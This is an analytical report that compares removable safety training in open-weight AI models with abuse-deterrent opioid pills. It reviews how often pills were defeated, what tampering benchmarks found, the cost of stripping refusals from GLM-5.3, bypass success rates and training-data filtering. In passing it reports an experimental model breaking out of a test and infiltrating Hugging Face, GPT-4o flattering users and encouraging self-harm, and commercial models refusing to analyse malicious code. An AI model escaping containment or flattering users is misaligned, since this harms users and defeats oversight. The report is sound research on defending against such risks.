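# What Removable Safeguards in Open-Weight AI Models Accomplish: Lessons from Tamper-Resistant Drugs

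## Two products with protections their users can remove

An open-weight AI model is one whose numerical parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. Developers usually train these models before release to decline harmful requests, such as for help with a cyberattack, but anyone who has the weights can undo that training. Tamper-resistant opioid painkillers have a similar weakness. Since 2010, drug makers have sold pills that resist crushing and dissolving, which makes them harder to snort or inject, but some users have found ways around the design.

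Drug researchers have spent more than a decade measuring who gave up on the new pills, who got past their protections and who moved to something else. Few such records exist for open-weight models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that the models' spread and use are hard to track. The pills are therefore one of the few sources of evidence on what a protection achieves when users can remove it.

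### What a download contains

Today's general-purpose AI runs on neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units connected to one another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, calls the strength of each connection a "weight". During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights each time the model makes mistakes. The weights encode both the model's knowledge and its behavior, and the model file contains no separate set of rules that a developer could lock.

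People often loosely call such models "open source", although the developer usually keeps back the training data and code. The weights are still enough to run the model and to change it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress that a company can open a closed model whenever it likes but cannot close an open one. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* is a joint document of the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

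In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on the AI marketplace OpenRouter were Chinese and open-weight, according to a Mozilla report that Hall cites in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open-weight models trail closed models at hacking tasks by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Users have good reasons to want open-weight models, because an organisation can run one on its own machines without sending data to anybody, adapt it to a narrow job, and count on it not to change suddenly.

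Safety training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Developers commonly do this by fine-tuning, which means further training a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Here the examples pair harmful requests with refusals, and the algorithm adjusts the weights until a refusal becomes the likely reply. Fine-tuning can also remove these refusals, even when nobody intends it to. Tse and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets weakened a model's refusals.

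*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) opens with an explanation, from earlier work by Jain and colleagues, of why a model still works after users remove its safeguards. According to this explanation, fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" over them. If that is right, safety training mostly teaches a model when to withhold an answer, and removing it leaves intact the knowledge behind the answer and everything else that made the model worth downloading.

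A company that runs a closed model on its own servers also has protections outside the model. It can screen requests and replies with classifiers, which are separate programs that flag harmful content. It can monitor how customers use the service and ban those who misuse it. These protections all depend on controlling access, as AISI notes, and a developer loses that control once someone downloads the weights. The developer can ship a classifier with the weights, but the person running the model can leave it off. Tse and colleagues still see some use in such add-ons against accidental misuse and unsophisticated users.

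The developer of a closed model can also withdraw a version after releasing it. After OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model in April 2025, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded over three million times a month. If that model had the same fault, OpenAI could publish a better version but could not replace the copies people already had.

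After a model's weights are released, safety training is the only remaining protection that works by making a capable model refuse. Tse and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that it is the only mitigation that continues to apply, since gaps in the model's knowledge also remain, as they acknowledge elsewhere. Safety training doesn't restrain models very much. When AISI ran its hacking tests on recent open-weight models, refusals hardly hindered the testers.

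### Why people crushed the pills

Ordinary painkillers wear off in a few hours, but an extended-release pill lasts longer because it contains a much larger dose and releases it slowly. OxyContin, which Purdue Pharma launched in 1996, delivered the opioid oxycodone over 12 hours, and by 2010 its annual sales exceeded $3 billion. As Alpert, Powell and Pacula explain in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, crushing or dissolving the tablet delivered the full 12-hour dose at once. This gave a far stronger high and could kill. Officials at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, had at first expected the slow release to discourage abuse.

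Drug makers responded with abuse-deterrent formulations, which are medicines made harder or less rewarding to crush, snort or inject. The FDA's guidance for manufacturers, *Abuse-Deterrent Opioids* (2015), covers several designs, of which three matter most here. The most common is a physical barrier, such as a tablet that is hard to grind or one that turns to gel in liquid. The second adds an antagonist, a drug that blocks the opioid's effect. It is sealed inside the pill and does nothing if the pill is swallowed whole, but crushing the pill releases it and spoils the high. The third adds something unpleasant, such as a substance that irritates the nose of anyone who snorts the powder.

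The FDA avoids calling these pills "tamper-resistant" because that term is already used in packaging rules. It counts a property as abuse-deterrent if it meaningfully reduces abuse, even when plenty of abuse continues. In stricter usage, deterrence means giving up an act because of its expected consequences. The antagonist and the irritant work partly that way. A hard tablet mostly creates friction, which is added effort, delay or expense that makes some people give up without making the act impossible. Safety training on an open-weight model is closer to the hard tablet, because nothing bad happens to the person who removes it.

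None of these designs stops the most common form of abuse, which is swallowing several intact pills, because, as the FDA explains, the product still has to deliver the opioid to the patient. Open-weight models have a similar limit. A model that helps a defender find flaws in software can help an attacker do the same, and refusals only block requests that look harmful.

Both protections also hinder people with legitimate purposes. Some patients cannot swallow tablets, and carers used to crush the original OxyContin to sprinkle it on food or give it through a feeding tube. The FDA wants opioids without abuse-deterrent properties to stay available for such patients, for example in hospices. Hall reports an example from AI. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a test and infiltrated Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Hugging Face tried to investigate with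 commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it turned to a Chinese open-weight model.

The reformulation of OxyContin is the case researchers know best. The FDA approved the new version on April 5, 2010, and on August 10 Purdue told the agency that it had stopped shipping the old one. The drug and its benefit to patients stayed the same, but the new tablet resisted crushing, breaking and dissolving better than the original and formed a thick gel in water, according to the FDA's *Determination That the OXYCONTIN (Oxycodone Hydrochloride) Drug Products…* (2013). In April 2013 the agency approved a label stating that these properties should make injection difficult and reduce snorting (FDA, 2013). It judged at the time that studies of actual use suggested, but did not confirm, a fall in such abuse. Other companies have since introduced abuse-deterrent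 opioids, but none offers as good a test, because OxyContin was one of the country's most abused medicines and the new version replaced the old one in pharmacies everywhere within months.

### What counts as a removable safeguard

A removable safeguard is a protection that a product's holder can take out while keeping the product useful. If removing the protection ruined the product, few people would do it. An OxyContin tablet still delivers oxycodone after its tamper resistance is defeated. A stripped model, meaning a copy of an open-weight model without its safety training, still writes code and answers questions.

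Some safeguards are harder to remove than others, and the useful measure is how much money, time and skill removal takes. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at most make removal onerous. A safeguard's tamper resistance is how much effort it withstands before the behaviour it blocks returns. Some researchers want to raise it until removing a model's safeguards takes nearly as many resources as training a new model.

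The definition excludes two other kinds of protection. One is a filter on a developer's server. Users may fool the filter, but they cannot remove it because they never hold it, and the developer can repair it the next day. The other is the absence of a capability the model never learned. Users have no safeguard to remove in that case and, as Tse and colleagues observe, nobody can reactivate the missing capability.

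The first boundary is harder to apply to hosted open-weight models, which many people use through a company's servers without downloading anything. Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. Vetted security partners tried it first, then a wider public could use it through Z.AI's service, and only later did the company publish the weights. While Z.AI held the only copies, its customers could not remove the model's safeguards. Once the weights were public, anyone who downloaded them could strip the safety training, but customers who stayed with the hosted service still faced whatever controls the host chose to run. So whether a safeguard is removable depends on whether the user has the weights, even for the same model at the same time.

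Hosted fine-tuning is a less clear case. Thinking Machines sells a service called Tinker, which lets customers retrain models that stay on the company's servers. This retraining can override refusals even though the customer never has the weights. But Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that the provider can monitor usage, maintain guardrails and revoke access. A customer who removes a model's safeguards there can use it only until the provider notices, so it seems right to leave this case out of the definition. These controls offer little reassurance when the same weights are also available for download, because customers can avoid the host's rules by running the model elsewhere.

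Filtering a model's training data falls outside the definition of a removable safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues removed text on dangerous biology before training, and the resulting models resisted long attempts to teach them the missing material. Filtering can still fail, because the models could use such information when someone supplied it with the question. But a person who strips safety training gains access to knowledge already in the model, whereas a person facing a filtered model has to find that knowledge elsewhere and supply it. A developer may well combine filtering with safety training, in which case only the refusals count as removable.

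### What the comparison has to answer

The defeat rate measures how often people defeat the safeguard. It means little unless readers know whether it is a share of people or of attempts, because the share of people who eventually succeed can be high even when most single attempts fail.

A safeguard that deters a curious teenager may delay a professional by less than an afternoon, so its value depends on which of them would otherwise have done the harm.

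Users blocked by a safeguard may move to another product, source or method, which is called displacement in this report and substitution in economics. Alpert and colleagues found that after 2010, heroin deaths rose most in the states where OxyContin misuse had been most common. A safeguard can therefore work as designed and still leave people no safer.

Regulatory credit is how much a regulator lowers its estimate of a product's risk because of a safeguard. The FDA gave the new OxyContin some credit when it approved the 2013 label. Thinking Machines gave refusals very little credit when it assessed its open-weight model Inkling before release. It trained versions that complied with harmful requests and examined whether they added to the danger from models already available.

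The two products differ most in whether one person's removal of the protection helps other people. Someone who gets past a hard tablet's protection has one dose and must repeat the work for the next tablet, but once someone removes the safeguards from a model file, everyone else can use copies of it.

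## How often reformulated pills were defeated

In *Abuse-Deterrent Formulations and the Prescription Opioid Abuse Epidemic in the United States*, Cicero and Ellis (2015) reported that 30 of the drug users they questioned had defeated the new OxyContin tablet and still mainly injected or snorted it. Those 30 were about 20% of the 153 participants who had ever abused the original OxyContin, and 34% of the 88 who had used both versions to get high. Of those 88, 20 had always mainly swallowed the pill and had little reason to tamper with it. The other 68 had mainly injected or snorted the old version, and 44% of them kept doing so with the new one.

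Strictly, a defeat rate is the share who succeeded among those who tried to get past the barrier. Nobody can calculate it from these interviews, because Cicero and Ellis did not count the people who tried and failed. The other 38 of the 68 people had switched to swallowing the new pill whole. If all 38 had first tried to tamper with it and failed, the success rate was 44%, and if none had tried, it was 100%. The rate could also be below 44%, since people who failed at once and gave up on the pill may never have counted as users of the new version.

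The 30 also include only people whose main way of taking the drug stayed the same. When Cicero and Ellis asked about every way people had taken it, about half of those who had experience with both pills said they had injected or snorted the new one at least once, compared with 93% for the old one.

The success rate among people who tried to defeat the pill measures how strong the barrier is. The 20% figure is more useful for judging the barrier's effect on OxyContin abuse, because that calculation should include people who gave up on the pill.

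Newer data have the same problem. *Motivations, perceived risk, and tampering of XTAMPZA ER and abuse-deterrent opioid drugs* reports a survey of people who misuse opioids. Among those who had misused Xtampza, an abuse-deterrent brand, 41% had tampered with it, though that was only 23 people. The share was 32% for other abuse-deterrent versions of extended-release oxycodone or hydrocodone, and 22% for versions without such protection. The shares are probably higher for protected pills because the protection had already put off less determined people, who then don't appear among those pills' users, rather than because it provokes tampering. The percentages also don't measure whether the tampering worked.

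### What people in treatment reported

Cicero's group was already surveying people who entered drug treatment when Purdue changed the pill, so it could compare answers from before and after. Cicero, Ellis and Hilary Surratt published early results in a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine* in July 2012, based on surveys of 2,566 people who mainly abused prescription opioids, taken between July 2009 and March 2012. According to Pharmacy Times' *Drug Abusers Go from OxyContin to Heroin* (2012), 35.6% named OxyContin as their main drug before the change, and 12.8% did so by the end. The share who had got high on OxyContin in the past 30 days fell less steeply, from 47.4% to 30.0%.

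Gaffney (2012), in *Drug Reformulations Lead to Shifting Patterns of Abuse*, called the first drop a 22.8% reduction, but it was a drop of 22.8 percentage points, or nearly two-thirds of the original level.

The researchers interviewed some of the patients at greater length. Citeline's *OxyContin Abuse-Deterrent Formulation Has Addicts Switching To Heroin* puts the number at 103, while the university's press release, published by Medical Xpress as *OxyContin formula change has many abusers switching to heroin* (2012), puts it at more than 125. Of the OxyContin users among them, 66% had switched to another opioid, most often heroin. The letter, which Gaffney quotes, reported "no evidence that OxyContin abusers ceased their drug abuse" because of the new pill.

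Cicero and Ellis's 2015 study extended the surveys to June 2014 and included people whose main drug was heroin, whom the earlier work had left out. In an anonymous questionnaire, 10,784 people entering 150 treatment programmes in 48 states answered which opioids they had used to get high in the past month. The share who had used OxyContin fell from 45.1% in the first half of 2009 to 26.0% in the second half of 2012, a relative fall of 42%. It then stopped falling and was 26.7% in the first half of 2014.

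To find out why, the researchers put further questions to 244 people in May and June 2014, including the 153 who had abused the original pill. They asked whether the new version had affected which drugs these people chose:

| Answer | People | Share of 153 |
|---|---|---|
| Kept using OxyContin | 51 | 33% |
| Replaced it with other drugs | 51 | 33% |
| Had not used OxyContin enough for it to matter | 46 | 30% |
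| Stopped using drugs altogether | 5 | 3% |

The share of people who switched here was half that in the 2012 letter, but part of the gap again comes from the denominator, which includes 46 light users. Without them, 48% switched and 5% stopped. Only 51 people kept using OxyContin, although 88 had used both versions, so at least 37 must have either tried the new pill and then given it up or never used OxyContin much.

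Of the 51 people who replaced OxyContin, 37 gave answers that the researchers could classify, and 26 of those (70%) named heroin. Alpert and colleagues later reported this as 70% of everyone who switched, but the other 14 people's choices are unknown, so the true share could be anywhere from 51% to 78%. Seventeen of the 26 said heroin was cheaper and easier to get than other opioids, and ten wanted a stronger high. One said it "became easier to find heroin than good Oxys". In the larger survey, heroin use rose fastest in 2011 and kept rising after OxyContin abuse had levelled off, so Cicero and Ellis concluded that the new pill could not be the only cause of the rise.

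### The fall outside treatment programmes

People in treatment are a small and unusual group. The National Survey on Drug Use and Health covers ordinary US households, and Alpert and colleagues found in its data that OxyContin misuse fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014. The estimate depends heavily on the years compared. From 2009 to 2013, misuse in the same survey fell by only 28%, which was not statistically significant, according to the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review's *Abuse-deterrent Formulations of Opioids* (2017).

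The institute, which assesses what medicines are worth, found 26 studies of abuse-deterrent opioids in everyday use, all of them about OxyContin. Most of those that measured abuse found a fall, of anywhere between 12% and 75%. These are some of the results it collected:

| People studied | Measure | Periods compared | Change in OxyContin abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| US population | Cases at poison centres | Oct 2008–Sept 2010 and Oct 2010–Mar 2012 | −38% |
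| US population | Cases at poison centres | July 2009–June 2010 and Jan 2011–June 2015 | −75% |
| People entering treatment (Cicero's surveys) | Abuse in past month | Jan 2009–June 2010 and Jan 2011–June 2014 | −42% |
| Recreational users in Kentucky | Abuse in past month | Before July 2010 and Oct 2010–Mar 2011 | −55% |
| Recreational users in Canada | Positive urine tests | A year earlier and July–Dec 2012 | −12% |
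| Recreational users in Australia | Abuse in past month | Jan–Mar 2014 and Apr–Sept 2014 | −57% |

The studies count different things over different periods, so averaging them would make little sense. They do agree on the direction.

Part of the fall could reflect fewer pills in circulation, since OxyContin prescriptions also declined. *The effect of an abuse-deterrent opioid formulation (OxyContin) on opioid abuse-related outcomes* (2016), a summary of ten studies, adjusts for this and still reports that abuse fell by 48% in poison-centre data, 32% in a national treatment system and 27% among people with a prescription for the drug.

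Abuse also fell most by the routes that a hard tablet should obstruct. American Medical News (2013) reported that in another treatment sample, injecting, snorting and other non-oral abuse fell by 71%, while oral abuse fell by 27%. Some people used to crush the old pill before swallowing it, which may explain part of the drop in oral abuse. The rest may have causes unrelated to the tablet, since a hard tablet is as easy to swallow whole as a soft one.

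### What users wrote on forums

To study what drug users told one another, McNaughton, Coplan and colleagues (2014), in *Monitoring of Internet Forums to Evaluate Reactions*, archived 6.9 million posts written on seven forums between January 2008 and September 2013. People who enter treatment or call a poison centre, by contrast, know that they are talking to an authority.

Before the reformulation, about six to eight posts in every 1,000 concerned OxyContin. The rate rose to nearly 11 when the new pill arrived and had dropped to 3.5 by the third quarter of 2013, while discussion of two other opioids, Vicodin and Dilaudid, stayed fairly steady. Posts recommending the old OxyContin had outnumbered posts warning against it by almost two to one, but warnings about the new pill slightly outnumbered recommendations. Posts about Vicodin and Dilaudid shifted toward recommendations.

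Trained readers found 5,677 posts about the new version. In 825 of them, the writer discussed a way to defeat it, and in 498 claimed to have succeeded. Those 498 posts are 9% of the total and 60% of the posts that discussed a method. Neither percentage measures the share of people who defeated the pill, since one person can post ten times and many who succeed never post. McNaughton and colleagues counted any use other than swallowing the pill whole as a success, and about half of the 498 posts involved swallowing it after altering it. Only 128 mentioned snorting and 41 injecting.

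Posts about defeating the pill became rarer over time, which McNaughton and colleagues take as a sign that few people managed it or cared to. But the decline could also mean that people had already found methods that worked. Of the 37 methods they counted, 24 appeared within the first two months, and someone who has read about a working method has no need to start a new discussion. Opinion of the pill also worsened, which supports their view, because people should have kept liking a pill they could easily defeat. However, some people who defeated it may still have been disappointed by the effect, and nobody could check the claims of success.

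### What laboratory tests could predict

Before a tamper-resistant pill goes on sale, technicians measure how well it withstands specific kinds of tampering, and volunteers rate how much they like the drug after taking it. These tests can show that one tablet takes more work to defeat than another, but not how many people will think the work worthwhile, what they will learn from each other, or what they will take instead if they give up.

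The ratings are hard to translate into behaviour. In one trial, 30 volunteers snorted both versions of OxyContin and rated their willingness to take each again on a scale up to 100. The new version scored 64 and the original about 90. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review notes that nobody has established how large a difference on such scales matters in practice. *Designing Opioids That Deter Abuse* gives the example of a 20% drop in liking, which might reduce abuse by any amount. The volunteers are mostly recreational users who are not dependent on opioids, and they receive single, controlled doses. The trials therefore leave out withdrawal, which makes people more persistent, and the effort of defeating the pill, which is most of the difficulty a hard tablet adds.

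A test of how well a pill resists snorting can also fail to predict that users will inject it instead. In 2012, the maker of Opana ER, another opioid painkiller, reformulated it with a barrier similar to OxyContin's, and users then switched from snorting it to injecting it. The institute links an outbreak of HIV and hepatitis C in Indiana to people injecting the reformulated pill with shared needles.

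### How far to trust the figures

Cicero and Ellis acknowledge that people in treatment may differ from people who never seek it. Their interviews also required an internet connection, and people online could more easily find out how others had defeated the pill, so the interviews may overstate how often people succeeded. The larger survey measures OxyContin's share among people entering treatment, which would fall if more heroin users entered treatment, even if just as many people abused OxyContin as before.

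Self-reports also contain mistakes. Green, Griffel and colleagues (2015) found in *How did you know you got the right pill?* that people still reported abusing the old OxyContin long after the new one had replaced it. Some may have had old stock, but others probably could not tell which version they had taken.

Drug companies paid for much of this research. Purdue employees co-wrote the forum study. Cicero's surveys are part of RADARS, a monitoring programme that fourteen drug companies support through subscriptions, although Cicero and Ellis state that the funders had no part in the work. The funding seems unlikely to explain the main result. The household survey, which is independent of Purdue, also recorded a fall, and Cicero's group published findings about heroin that no maker of abuse-deterrent pills would have wanted. Janoff, Perrin and colleagues (2016) accept in *Protocol*, the plan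 for an overdose study that Purdue funded, that abuse levelled off after its initial fall and that people can still inject, snort or swallow the new pill to get high.

A bigger worry is that other policies caused the fall. Around 2010, states were expanding databases that track opioid prescriptions, regulators were pressing for better training of doctors, and Florida was closing clinics that handed out painkillers freely. A simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of these policies from those of the new tablet. But policies aimed at all opioids should have reduced misuse of all opioids, and some of the evidence is specific to OxyContin. *Interventions to Reduce Opioid Use in Youth At-Risk and in Treatment*, a review of earlier studies, cites a 50% drop in new OxyContin misuse among people aged 12 to 21 between 2010 and 2012, with no similar drop for other prescription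 opioids. Alpert and colleagues found that OxyContin misuse fell further in states where it had been more common. This finding is weaker than it looks, because unusually high survey readings tend to drift back down anyway. Together, the two findings make it likely that the new tablet caused a good part of the fall.

### What the barrier did for OxyContin

The new tablet probably cut abuse of OxyContin by between a quarter and a half, and cut injecting and snorting of it by more. Among people who had mainly injected or snorted the old pill and went on to use the new one, 44% kept injecting or snorting, but much of the decline came from people who stopped using OxyContin, many of whom switched to another drug.

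Street prices fit this account. The RADARS System found that reformulated OxyContin and Opana ER sold illegally for 27% to 38% less than the originals. Buyers evidently disliked the barrier but still paid more than 60% of the old price.

Defeated pills are also not the main reason abuse stopped falling after 2012. Of the 88 people who had used both versions, 58 now mainly swallowed the new one, whether they had always swallowed the pills or had switched to doing so. A stronger barrier would not have stopped them, and abuse that a hard tablet cannot prevent may account for most of the harm. In Canada, according to *Reframing the Overdose Crisis*, most opioid deaths did not involve injecting, snorting or smoking drugs meant to be swallowed.

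In *Harder-to-abuse OxyContin doesn't stop illicit use* (2015), a Washington University press release, Cicero called the new pill "useful as a first line of defense", which seems about right for the product itself. The surveys may also miss a benefit, because some people who start by swallowing opioids later snort or inject them, and a hard tablet might stop a few from doing so. Cicero and Ellis had no data on whether it did.

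## What it costs to remove safety training from a model

The evidence on removing safeguards from open-weight models comes from researchers who attack the safeguards and record what it takes. Nobody seems to have asked people who remove safeguards how often they succeed, as Cicero and Ellis asked drug users about OxyContin. Like laboratory tests of pills, the researchers' experiments can't show how many people will try. They are a better guide to what happens when someone does, because researchers attack the same file everyone else downloads.

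Ordinary safety training costs little to remove. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that in 2026 Anthropic, which makes the closed model Claude, removed the refusals from one of the most capable open-weight models for about $4,400 worth of computing. Developers can build a stronger barrier by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, but this works only for some kinds of knowledge, and falling computing costs will weaken it.

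### Why refusals come off easily

A large model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when it processes trillions of tokens (words or parts of words). Safety training comes later and uses far less text. On the "wrapper" account, it leaves that knowledge in place. Removing the knowledge would protect better, but Casper and colleagues point out that this is hard once a model has learned it.

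Some of the best evidence for this account comes from an experiment with harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues took a model that knew about dangerous biology and applied circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen topics. The model then did badly on questions about dangerous biology, but the safeguard soon stopped working when they trained the model further on ordinary encyclopedia text. That text could hardly have taught the model specialist virology, so it had probably kept the knowledge all along. Models that had never seen the biology material did not improve after the same extra training.

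Circuit breaking is supposed to change a model more deeply than refusal training does. If it leaves the model's knowledge intact, ordinary safety training almost certainly does too.

### Why measures of resistance disagree

Researchers usually measure tamper resistance in training steps. In each step, the algorithm processes a batch of examples and adjusts the weights slightly. Some researchers also report the amount of data, the money spent or how much of the blocked behaviour came back, and these measures can give different results for the same safeguard.

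The amount of computing in a training step depends on the batch size and the size of the model. The longest attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran took 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, or about 30,000 tokens a step. Someone who used larger batches would get through the same text in fewer steps. A step also takes roughly ten times as much computing on a model ten times the size. An attack's cost in money reflects both batch size and model size, but it varies with the price of renting chips and doesn't measure the skill required.

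Who tests a defence makes a bigger difference. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) repeats an observation by Casper and colleagues that papers proposing a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps. When other researchers attack the best defences, they get through in several hundred. One likely reason is that a defence's inventors try only a few versions of each attack, while a determined person can keep changing the settings until something works.

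Researchers also have to decide what counts as success, because a model that agrees to every harmful request is useless to an attacker if its answers are nonsense. When Hossain and colleagues made Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model, as harmful as they could regardless of side effects, its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning fell from 59% to 18%. The forum study of OxyContin had a similar problem, since people who got around the pill's tamper resistance could still be disappointed by the effect.

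Even when a test simply measures knowledge, its format can determine whether a safeguard appears to have held. O'Brien and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about biology and found that always picking the longest answer got 46% of them right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version of the test in which the model never saw the options side by side. One kind of tampering worked surprisingly well against their models on the multiple-choice test but failed on the other version.

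### How published defences did under the same tests

Hossain and colleagues released their benchmark in February 2026 so that researchers could compare models and defences under the same conditions. They tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each with at most 8 billion parameters. Seven kinds were meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, and the other two were ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data.

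For each combination of model and tampering, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result among those where the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro. This is the same general test that showed the damage to Qwen3-8B. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complies and how specific and convincing its answers are.

Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no added defence reached between 0.86 and 0.90. One of them, Mistral-7B-Instruct, had scored 0.64 before tampering, so it had little protection to lose. Larger models did no better in preliminary tests. After fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version under the same kind of tampering.

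Five of the 21 models were copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had already hardened with published defences. In a further experiment, Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences themselves, each to the same three models:

| Defence | Average harmfulness after malicious tampering | General ability (MMLU-Pro score) |
|---|---|---|
| TAR | Fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model, with no effect on the other two | 0.18 in the inventors' own version, against about 0.45 without the defence |
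| CTRL and T-Vaccine | Still 0.70 or higher on Llama models | 0.07–0.09 on Llama models, against 0.38–0.46 without the defence |
| Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD | Within 0.04 of the undefended model on two of the three | Booster lowered one model's score by 0.14 |

TAR, which trains a model against simulated tampering, did best, though not by much. The version its inventors released reduced worst-case harmfulness by 0.12. Few people would want to download that version, since it had lost more than half of its MMLU-Pro score before anyone attacked it, partly because it stopped giving answers in the requested format.

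Defences held up better against weaker tampering. Hossain and colleagues cut the training short and made only 2% of the examples harmful. With carefully chosen settings, Booster kept one Qwen model's score at 0.07, compared with 0.56 for the undefended model. The gains on other models were smaller, and both defences they tested this way failed against full-strength tampering, with scores of 0.82 or more.

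Such a defence could still help a company that sells fine-tuning and screens its customers' data, or someone whose dataset accidentally includes a few harmful examples. But a person who has the weights and wants to remove the safety training has no reason to use the weaker version.

### Safeguards lost by accident

Fine-tuning on harmless data also made models more harmful, usually with little loss of ability. Hossain and colleagues report that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average harmfulness score of 0.35 across the two tests that used harmless data. A version hardened with CRL, which builds on circuit breaking, scored 0.26. CRL made almost no difference against malicious tampering, so accidental damage to safety training seems easier to prevent than deliberate removal.

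These figures probably overstate the typical accident. The researchers picked the most harmful result out of 40 settings, whereas a business would pick the setting that worked best for its own task. The business might not notice any damage, because the model would still do that task and its staff wouldn't be sending it harmful requests.

Adapting a model to a particular job is one of the main reasons to download it, and doing so can weaken its refusals. Taking OxyContin as directed, by contrast, doesn't make the next tablet easier to crush. It is risky to infer intent from the number of open-weight models with weak refusals, because some of their owners never meant to remove safeguards.

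### Bypassing and removing GLM-5.3's refusals

People can also get harmful answers from a model without changing its weights, by using it in a way that its refusals don't catch. Such a bypass is closer to crushing a pill than removal is, because the safeguard stays in the model and may still stop the next request. Removal changes the weights, so the altered copy complies with anyone who uses it.

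Tests of how well a model resists bypasses may reveal little about how hard it is to remove its safety training. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured that model's resistance to bypasses and judged its performance on safeguards and security to be mixed. CAISI recognises that people who run the model on their own machines can get around its safeguards whatever the score.

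Z.ai tried to protect the next version, GLM-5.3. According to the reporters Baptista and Chen, the company said it had added systems to screen risky requests, systems to monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights. Vonk notes that Z.ai used the two weeks between launching the model and releasing its weights to finish its safety tests and strengthen the protections.

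Anthropic tested the result in September 2026. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple methods got past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. According to Vonk, one bypass worked 64% of the time and another 92%, while removing the safeguards worked every time. Anthropic made only 50 attempts with each method, so the first bypass's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from a half to three-quarters.

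GLM-5.3 originally refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests. After Anthropic removed this safeguard, the model refused between 2% and 12% of them and did as well as before on science questions.

The removal took about 2,200 GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most AI. At about $2 an hour, the total was about $4,400. Anthropic estimates that a team with previous experience would need closer to 600 GPU-hours, or $1,200. By that estimate, inexperience accounts for nearly three-quarters of the cost. Neither figure includes the staff's time. Z.ai's two extra weeks did not push the computing cost of removal above $4,400.

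Fasano and colleagues add that the same attacks did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The comparison mostly shows the advantage of keeping the weights private, and it doesn't mean that Claude's safety training is harder to remove. Vonk explains that Anthropic could try only one of the three methods on Claude through its normal service, and Claude refused. The service does not allow the other bypass, and removing the safety training requires the weights, which outsiders don't have.

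Anthropic also competes with Z.ai and sells access to closed models, so a finding that open weights are unsafe suits its business. The removal result is still easy to believe, because Hossain and colleagues, most of whom work at universities, found that every open-weight model they tested could be made to stop refusing requests while keeping most of its abilities.

### Leaving the knowledge out

To test how well filtering the training data protects a model, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. One was trained on the unfiltered data. For the others, a program searched each document for a list of words associated with dangerous biology, such as "pathogen".

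The strictest filter removed every document with at least two listed terms, which was about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. Many of these were about harmless biology. In a milder version, a second program checked the flagged documents in the final stage and restored the harmless ones, which reduced the share removed in that stage to about 5%. The second program used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests.

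The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on scientific text about the missing topics. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training had withstood. Fine-tuning on harmless data did not weaken them either. No defence tested by Hossain and colleagues did nearly as well, although those tests measured refusals rather than knowledge.

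Filtering has a known gap, which is that a model can still use information supplied with the question. O'Brien and colleagues measured this by writing 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asking them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model closed this gap, but every combination of defences failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

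O'Brien and colleagues argue that this gap may matter less than it seems, because a person who can find the right document could read it themselves. That is reasonable when the answer is in one abstract, but less convincing when the work involves finding and combining many papers that a beginner would struggle to understand, because a model that can search for and read them would be a real help.

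Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that it can keep knowledge of a whole scientific field out of a model, but that it doesn't give lasting protection against narrow scientific topics or simpler tendencies, such as toxic language or compliance with harmful requests. One attempt to apply it to OpenAI's gpt-oss failed. The researchers leave open whether it could work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, so a developer worried about cyberattacks can't count on filtering to make up for weak refusals.

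The experiment's test questions covered harmless knowledge related to biological threats, so a low score does not prove that a model would be useless for causing harm. The models were small, and the researchers stopped training them once the unfiltered one could answer half the questions on a public version of the test. Nobody knows whether filtering would hold up as well in a model the size of GLM-5.3.

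### How long a cost barrier lasts

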